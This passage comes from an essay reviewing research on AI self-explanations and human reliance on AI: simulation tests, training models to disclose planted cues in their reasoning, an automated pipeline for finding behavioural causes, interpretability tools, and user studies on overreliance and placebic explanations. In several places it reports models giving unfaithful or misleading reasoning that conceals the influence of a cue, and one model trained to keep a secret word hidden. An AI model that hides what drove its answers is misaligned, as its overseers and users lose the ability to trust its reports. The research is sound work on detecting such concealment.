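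Scoring also affects the comparison between people and the AI judges in Hong and Roth's own study. People had to guess every time, but the judges could decline, which the researchers counted as a wrong answer. In one of the tests, the weaker judge's accuracy rose from 36 to 66 per cent with GPT-4's reasoning, an apparent gain of 30 points. But the judge also answered more of the questions with the reasoning, 77 per cent rather than 44. On the questions it answered, its accuracy rose only from 81 to 85 per cent. If the researchers had replaced each declined answer with a coin toss, the gain would have been about 14 points. So the explanations helped this judge more than they helped people, but the scoring roughly doubled the apparent benefit.

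GPT-4 was also an old model by the time of the study, and newer ones might explain themselves better. I think the differences in material and in the predictors matter more, but the two studies can't separate their effects. Giving people the same patient and employee records would separate them.

### Reasoning, justifications and highlighted sentences

Later experiments suggest that the form of a self-explanation can matter a great deal on some tasks. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had three small language models answer questions about short passages, and an AI model, GPT-5 mini, predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. No people took part. These were the gains in exactly correct predictions:

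| Explanation | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 18 to 24 |
| Justification written afterwards | 3 to 4 |
| The sentence in the passage that most influenced the answer | 10 to 17 |
| The most influential word or phrase | −1 to +1 |
| The selected evidence, rewritten fluently by another AI model | about 2 |

An attribution method selected the sentences and words, not the answering model. Presenting the evidence in better prose did not help, and quoting only the right sentence helped several times as much as the model's own justification.

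The large gain for reasoning contradicts Chen and colleagues' finding that the order makes no clear difference, and in Hong and Roth's earlier study the AI judges even did slightly better with justifications. The passages may explain the conflict, because a model that works through a passage in writing is likely to mention facts that also answer the next question. In one case, the model wrote that the passage did not mention an "Office of Eastern Medicine", and the next question asked when that office was founded. The predictor only had to conclude that the model would give no answer.

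A further test supports this reading. Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points and predictions of the other models' answers by 18. Most of what the predictor learned was therefore about the passage, not about Llama. Such information would still help a user, but not with questions on which the models differ.

### Asking a model to reverse its own answer

Programs usually find counterfactual explanations by searching, but a user can also ask a language model to propose one directly, then check it by giving the edited text back to the model.

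Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten models with between one billion and more than 70 billion parameters. Each model classified a text, edited it as little as possible to reverse the classification, and then classified the edited version. The texts were film reviews and pairs of sentences in which one might logically follow from the other. Larger models reversed their classification more often, by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size, and their edits more often fell on words that people had marked as relevant.

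A model that can edit a text to reverse its own answer does not necessarily have self-knowledge. Anyone can make a favourable film review unfavourable by replacing "wonderful" with "terrible", and any competent classifier will then change its answer. A larger model may do better simply because it understands reviews better and classifies them more sensibly. A successful edit is still useful to a user because it verifies one change that reverses the model's answer, but it does not reveal which other changes would do so.

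In one version of the experiment, the model had to name the key evidence for its answer and then edit that evidence. Its edits became smaller and overlapped more with the words that people had marked, but they reversed its answer less often. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that the prompt made the explanations look better while making them less faithful. Users who judge an explanation by whether it cites what they would have cited are the most likely to be misled.

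### Training models to explain themselves

Ordinary training may reward explanations for being plausible. Developers could instead reward explanations that help an outsider predict the model. *Self-CTRL* (2026) takes this approach and gives the deliberately crude example of a model that explains that it refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". That would be a bad policy, but if the explanation were true, a user would know exactly when the model would refuse too much or too little.

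Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, mostly trained models to admit the influence of planted cues. A cue is a remark in the prompt such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". The training repeats these steps:

1. The model answers a question twice, once with the cue and once without it.
2. A second AI model reads the reasoning for the first answer and predicts the other one.
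3. If the prediction is wrong, the reasoning was misleading. The model rewrites it to acknowledge the cue, until the second AI model predicts correctly or ten attempts have failed.
4. The developers train the model to produce the helpful reasoning and avoid the misleading kind.

The training also penalises a model for attributing its answer to a cue that had no effect. It does not discourage the model from following cues, so a trained model may defer to professors just as much, but a reader should be able to tell when it has done so.

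With gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the method raised the second model's score for detecting the influence of cues by 35 points. The score combines how often the second model detects a real influence with how often it correctly finds none. Describing the test to gpt-oss in the prompt, or telling it to reason for longer, helped less.

On general questions with no planted cue, such as the same question about a different substance, training improved predictions by only 2 points. A model can learn to disclose planted cues because it always has to disclose the same kind of fact, whereas its answer to a general question may depend on anything it knows or assumes. The training did not even carry over to cues against an answer rather than for one. A high score on planted cues is therefore weak evidence that a model will disclose influences that were not planted.

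### Finding causes that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues built a pipeline called CHIVE to collect more varied examples. It runs a language model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly taken from real conversations, and samples 30 responses to each. A second AI model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks through the responses for unexpected behaviour. It then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. Another AI then judges how well these experiments support the proposed explanation. Each investigation costs one or two dollars.

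One investigation concerned a short function in an animation script:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

The function picks a whole number from 0 up to one less than its first argument, then adds the second. `randomNum(10, 2)` therefore returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma 3 27B misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, typically as 2 to 9. When the investigator renamed the arguments `a` and `b`, Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not. Gemma evidently relied on names that suggest a range instead of working through the arithmetic.

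A programmer who has read this explanation can expect similar mistakes wherever names are misleading. Other investigations found equally specific causes. In one, a model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted" instead, the story stayed a comedy.

Karvonen and colleagues then used such experiments to train models to predict their own behaviour. After a model responded, they asked it whether a particular edit to the prompt would have changed its response, and trained it on the correct answer, "yes" or "no". The trained models became substantially better at this on new investigations, including ones based on prompts from an automated testing tool not used in training. They also became better at recognising whether a planted hint had changed their answers, without being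 trained on hints. In most of these tests, they did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that judged their behaviour by reading the same conversations.

To test whether the trained models were introspecting, the researchers trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, on data about themselves and on data about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The training had apparently taught them facts about a model's behaviour that any reader could learn from the data. This is compatible with Mayne and colleagues' finding of a small advantage, since they used a different task and compared explanations by models without this training. Together, the two results suggest that a model has little private knowledge that would make it a better source on its own behaviour than a well-informed outsider.

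A "yes" or "no" also falls short of an explanation, because the user must already suspect the right cause to ask about it. The researchers trained models to state causes in their own words, with mixed results. A very large Qwen model improved from 59 to 68 per cent at attributing its answers to planted hints, but the small one did not improve. On the new investigations, the trained explanations helped weak AI predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

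### Explanations read from internal activity

Researchers who distrust a model's own account can instead examine its internal activity, the numbers its layers compute as it processes a text. The chart of a chatbot's traits and the probes that predict a model's success, both described earlier, relied on this activity. A description of it in words might be as easy to understand as the model's own account and based on better evidence.

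Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that produce such descriptions:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a free description of the activity at a chosen point in the text.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks the activity down into a few active patterns, each of which has a short label such as a topic or concept.

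The test used claims from the CHIVE investigations, for example that renaming the arguments would change Gemma's description of `randomNum`. An AI predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions it could also use one of the tools up to five times. The false claims were about edits that the investigator had thought promising but that made little difference, so the predictor could not rule them out as implausible.

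None of the tools improved the predictor's accuracy, whether the model under study was Gemma 3 27B or Qwen3-8B. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night tuning the prompts and settings for each tool, but this did not help.

The predictor did use the tools' output. Sometimes the output helped, for instance by revealing that the model had memorised an association, but about as often it lacked the relevant information or was misleading. It usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. An AI judge found that the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 per cent of the true claims. For `randomNum`, a description that mentions argument names and number ranges adds little, because both are already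 visible in the conversation. To help the predictor, the description must identify the names as the cause of the error.

Earlier tests of the same kinds of tool were much more encouraging. Researchers gave a model a hidden quirk by training it further on a narrow set of examples, then measured whether the tools helped an investigator find the quirk. One model had learned to keep a particular word secret. The investigator could look for a concept that was active as the model began its reply but appeared nowhere in the conversation, and that concept was often the secret word. Such training leaves something foreign in the model, which the tools are good at detecting, whereas the causes of ordinary behaviour are usually already in the prompt and don't stand out.

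Ordinary behaviour is the more relevant case for users, but the result has limits. All three tools read the model's activity, while the link between a cause and its effect may be stored in the weights, or may be present in the activity in a form that current tools miss. The researchers did not let the predictor alter the activity and observe the effect, because that would have come close to running the experiment whose outcome it was supposed to predict. They also do not know how well a perfect predictor could have done. The test is only a proxy, because every behaviour in it had a cause that an edit to the prompt could expose.

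Defenders of the tools often say they are meant to suggest hypotheses, which researchers can then test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested a hypothesis. In one, a model had replied in Russian to an English prompt because its training data wrongly paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. In all four cases, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. An investigator with access to a good language model would probably have thought of the same hypotheses without examining the internals of the model being studied, though four cases are a small sample and the autoencoder may have suggested the hypotheses sooner.

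## Explanations that convince without informing

GPT-4's explanations made Hong and Roth's volunteers much more confident in their predictions but hardly more accurate. A researcher who had only asked the volunteers how well they understood GPT-4 would probably have called the explanations a success. Many evaluations of explainable AI rely on users' ratings of their own understanding, and they often fail to distinguish between several different effects.

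### Satisfaction, trust, understanding and reliance

| Effect | What it is | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Finding an explanation clear and useful | Ask for ratings of the explanation |
| Trust | Believing that the system will perform well | Ask for ratings of the system |
| Understanding | Having a mental model that predicts the system correctly | Set a prediction test |
| Appropriate reliance | Following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong | Compare people's decisions with the correct answers |

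Users can be more satisfied with an explanation that leaves them understanding the system less. If a bank replaces a confusing but faithful chart with a friendly sentence that wrongly gives low income as the reason for a refusal, its loan officers may be happier but will be worse at predicting what the system will do. Better understanding can also reduce trust. Students in a study by Ribeiro and colleagues rightly lost trust in a bad classifier when they saw that it was relying on snow.

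A more realistic level of trust can even make reliance worse. In the earlier example of 100 applications, the lender is wrong about all 20 from one branch and right about the other 80. An officer who follows every decision will be right 80 times. If the officer learns that one decision in five is wrong, but not which ones, and overrules 20 at random, this will on average reverse 16 correct decisions and 4 wrong ones, so the officer will be right 68 times. An officer who knows that the branch's decisions are wrong will overrule those 20 and be right every time, even without understanding the lender's rule.

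The officer who guesses and the officer who knows about the branch both follow the lender 80 times out of 100. Acceptance rates therefore don't show whether people rely on a system appropriately. Researchers have to count overreliance (accepting a wrong output) separately from underreliance (rejecting a correct one).

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People overestimate their understanding of many things besides AI. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a 2002 study in which Rozenblit and Keil asked participants to rate how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers. Participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, answered a question about the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, the ratings were lower. The overestimate, which Rozenblit and Keil called the illusion of explanatory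 depth, was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

One possible cause is that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests. Another is that people who can name a system's main parts assume they know how the parts work together. A SHAP chart could easily encourage this mistake, because it names the features and gives each a number but does not show how they combine.

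Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested whether people who use SHAP have the same illusion. Participants played the part of private lenders. They saw a table of 16 loan requests with a model's estimate of each borrower's risk of default, and coloured cells showed which features had raised or lowered the estimate. They could also call up more requests or invent their own. The 107 people who took part online rated their understanding five times, on a scale from 1 to 7:

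| Stage | Average rating |
|---|---|
| After seeing the model's estimates alone | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP values | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 4.61 |
| After answering eight prediction questions | 4.63 |
| After learning their score | 3.64 |

Participants answered an average of 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Their ratings hardly changed while they were doing badly on the test and fell only when they saw the results. This is worrying because users at work rarely get such a score.

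Another 40 people took part with a moderator present and spent more than twice as long exploring the SHAP values. Their average rating fell from 4.60 to 3.95 when they had to write down how the model worked, so the exercise seems to work better for people who take it seriously. They scored only slightly higher on the test, at 2.85.

The online participants already rated their understanding above the middle of the scale before they saw any explanation, and the SHAP values added only 0.42, so the values did not cause most of the illusion. Everyone took the test with SHAP values, so the experiment did not measure how much the values helped with prediction.

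Training in machine learning does not remove the problem. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted people's income, along with charts explaining it. Some participants saw SHAP charts, and the others saw charts of a generalised additive model, a readable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For instance, they had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the model predict unusually high incomes at that age, but only four participants noticed.

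On average, the data scientists found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One said of the jump at age 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than the others did, but no less confidence in the explanations, and they were about as willing to deploy the model. About two-thirds of all participants thought the model was ready for deployment. Fewer than 6 per cent could accurately say what the scores on any of the charts meant, and many mistook them for the model's predictions. More experienced participants read the charts better and were less willing to deploy the model.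 All the participants were developers rather than users, but a loan officer with less training is unlikely to read such charts better.

### Trust without information

An explanation may increase trust even if it contains no information. In a psychology experiment, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier to copy five pages. Only 60 per cent agreed when the researcher gave no reason, but 94 per cent agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. Almost as many, 93 per cent, agreed when the researcher said "because I have to make copies", which added no information to the request.

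In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried the same idea with a diet app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, but the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw empty ones, such as that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

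| Number of people out of 10 who | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Groups of ten are too small to establish how large the effect is. The empty explanations also had some content. One promised the best result from the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it, and that promise may have persuaded people to choose the salad. Eiband and colleagues sensibly recommend comparing real explanations with empty ones as well as with no explanation. Otherwise researchers cannot tell whether people respond to the content or just to the presence of an explanation.

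Other experiments give mixed results. *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024) tested 162 people with an unreliable system on a task that was hard to judge. Those who saw potentially misleading explanations trusted the system more than those who saw only its predictions. But in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, people judged whether Eurovision songs were winners or losers, and fewer followed the AI when it came with bogus explanations. In a master's thesis, Papenmeier found that nonsensical explanations can reduce trust, and that meaningful ones could not make people trust a bad classifier. The results may differ because people more easily dismiss bad reasons when they have their own opinion, as most people do about a song.

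A longer explanation from a language model can be enough to raise people's confidence in its answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o were correct. In one experiment, the explanations varied in length and in how sure of the answer they sounded. Some were long (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some were short, and some consisted only of a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". People were more confident after long explanations than after short ones, and least confident after the bare statements.

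In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations did not help people tell correct answers from wrong ones. The chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements; guessing would give 0.5. Both figures are low partly because the researchers varied how sure the explanations sounded regardless of whether the answers were right.

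With the models' ordinary explanations, people reached about 0.59 to 0.60, while the probabilities the models assigned to their own answers reached 0.75 to 0.78. The probabilities therefore contained information about likely errors that readers could not get from the explanations. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) argues that presenting such text as an explanation, to users who expect one, is a "dark pattern", a design that works against its users.

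### Preferences, predictions and real decisions

Ratings would still be useful if people preferred the explanations that led them to better decisions. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested this with photographs of food in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*. A simulated AI, which was right 75 per cent of the time, judged whether the fat content of a meal was above a certain percentage. It explained its judgements either by listing the ingredients it had recognised or by showing four pictures of meals it considered similar.

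In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers. In another, 65 people saw its answers and explanations and made the decision themselves.

| | Ingredient list | Similar meals |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: share who preferred this kind | 38% | 62% |
| Deciding: share who preferred this kind | 63% | 37% |
| Deciding: accuracy when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
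| Deciding: accuracy when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

People making decisions preferred the ingredient lists and trusted the AI more when it provided them, but they caught more of its mistakes with the pictures. In one case, the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, an error people could see at a glance from the pictures. Hase and Bansal also found that people's ratings did not predict which explanations would help them.

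The results also cast doubt on prediction tests, which showed no difference between the two kinds of explanation. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that a prediction task forces people to study an explanation they could ignore when making a decision. However, their test was easier than Hase and Bansal's, because participants predicting the system's output for a meal could see the explanation for that meal and the meal's true fat content. Even a better test might not measure whether people know the error boundary.

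Explanations improved decisions overall. People were right 46 per cent of the time on their own, 68 per cent with the AI's answers, and 74 per cent with answers and explanations. But anyone who had accepted every answer would have scored 75 per cent. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found the same weakness in eight earlier experiments, where explanations improved people's performance but the AI alone would have done better. The explanations might have worked only by persuading people to accept the answers of a more accurate AI.

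Bansal and colleagues chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well: judging whether reviews of beers and books were favourable, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. Their studies involved 1,626 people. Those who worked with the AI saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. Together they reached 89 per cent without explanations and 88 per cent with the most influential words highlighted. Explanations brought no clear improvement on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. Their accuracy rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong, so the benefit and the harm largely cancelled out.

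The book reviews were an exception, as highlighting raised accuracy by about 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could easily spot most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews and may have learned to rely on it less.

Researchers also tried giving reasons for the AI's second choice whenever it had low confidence in its first. People then agreed with its low-confidence answers less often. Doubting an answer helps only if the person can find a better one, and people's decisions did not clearly improve.

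### When explanations improve reliance

Explanations have reduced overreliance when they exposed wrong answers and made checking much easier than doing the task unaided. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. If reading an explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, people may reasonably skip it and accept the answer.

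In five experiments, a total of 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some people also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

The highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit on mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, but it reduced overreliance on mazes of 50 by 50. Explanations also worked better when they were easier to follow. A route written out as "left, up, right" took more effort to compare with the maze than a highlighted one. People relied on wrong suggestions less when they could earn more money for correct answers.

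These experiments show that explanations do not always make people too trusting, but the maze is an unusually favourable case. A highlighted route is close to a proof because users can check it against the walls. By contrast, a loan officer can confirm every item in a faithful list of the features behind a decision and still not know whether the applicant will repay. The route also helps only with the maze in front of the user, who could make perfect decisions with it and learn nothing about when the AI tends to fail.

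Designers can also make people think before they accept an answer, for example by delaying it. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that such measures, called cognitive forcing functions, reduced overreliance more than showing explanations alone. But they helped people who enjoy demanding thinking much more than they helped others. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, these measures also made people accept fewer of the AI's correct answers, and people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A bank that chose the design its officers preferred could easily pick the wrong one.

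A related approach has people commit to an answer before they see the system's. If the two answers differ, the person has a specific reason to examine the explanation. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people performed best when they answered first. Dodge and colleagues' review procedure, which helped people find flaws in a game-playing agent, also began by having people write down what they thought should happen.

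Asking users for a preliminary answer takes time on every decision and is worthwhile only if their judgement is good enough to catch some of the system's errors. Most of Steyvers and colleagues' participants lacked the specialist knowledge to answer their multiple-choice questions. When they replaced a model's answer with a different one, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model had been right on 39 per cent of the same questions.

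For such users, an honest warning that the model is unsure may be more useful than an argument for its answer. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of such warnings by counting only the cases in which an explanation's wording expressed about as much confidence as the model's internal probability justified. In those cases, people's confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and they were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, because they didn't know what to choose instead of the answers they doubted. Outside an experiment, they could have looked up the doubtful answers or asked an expert.
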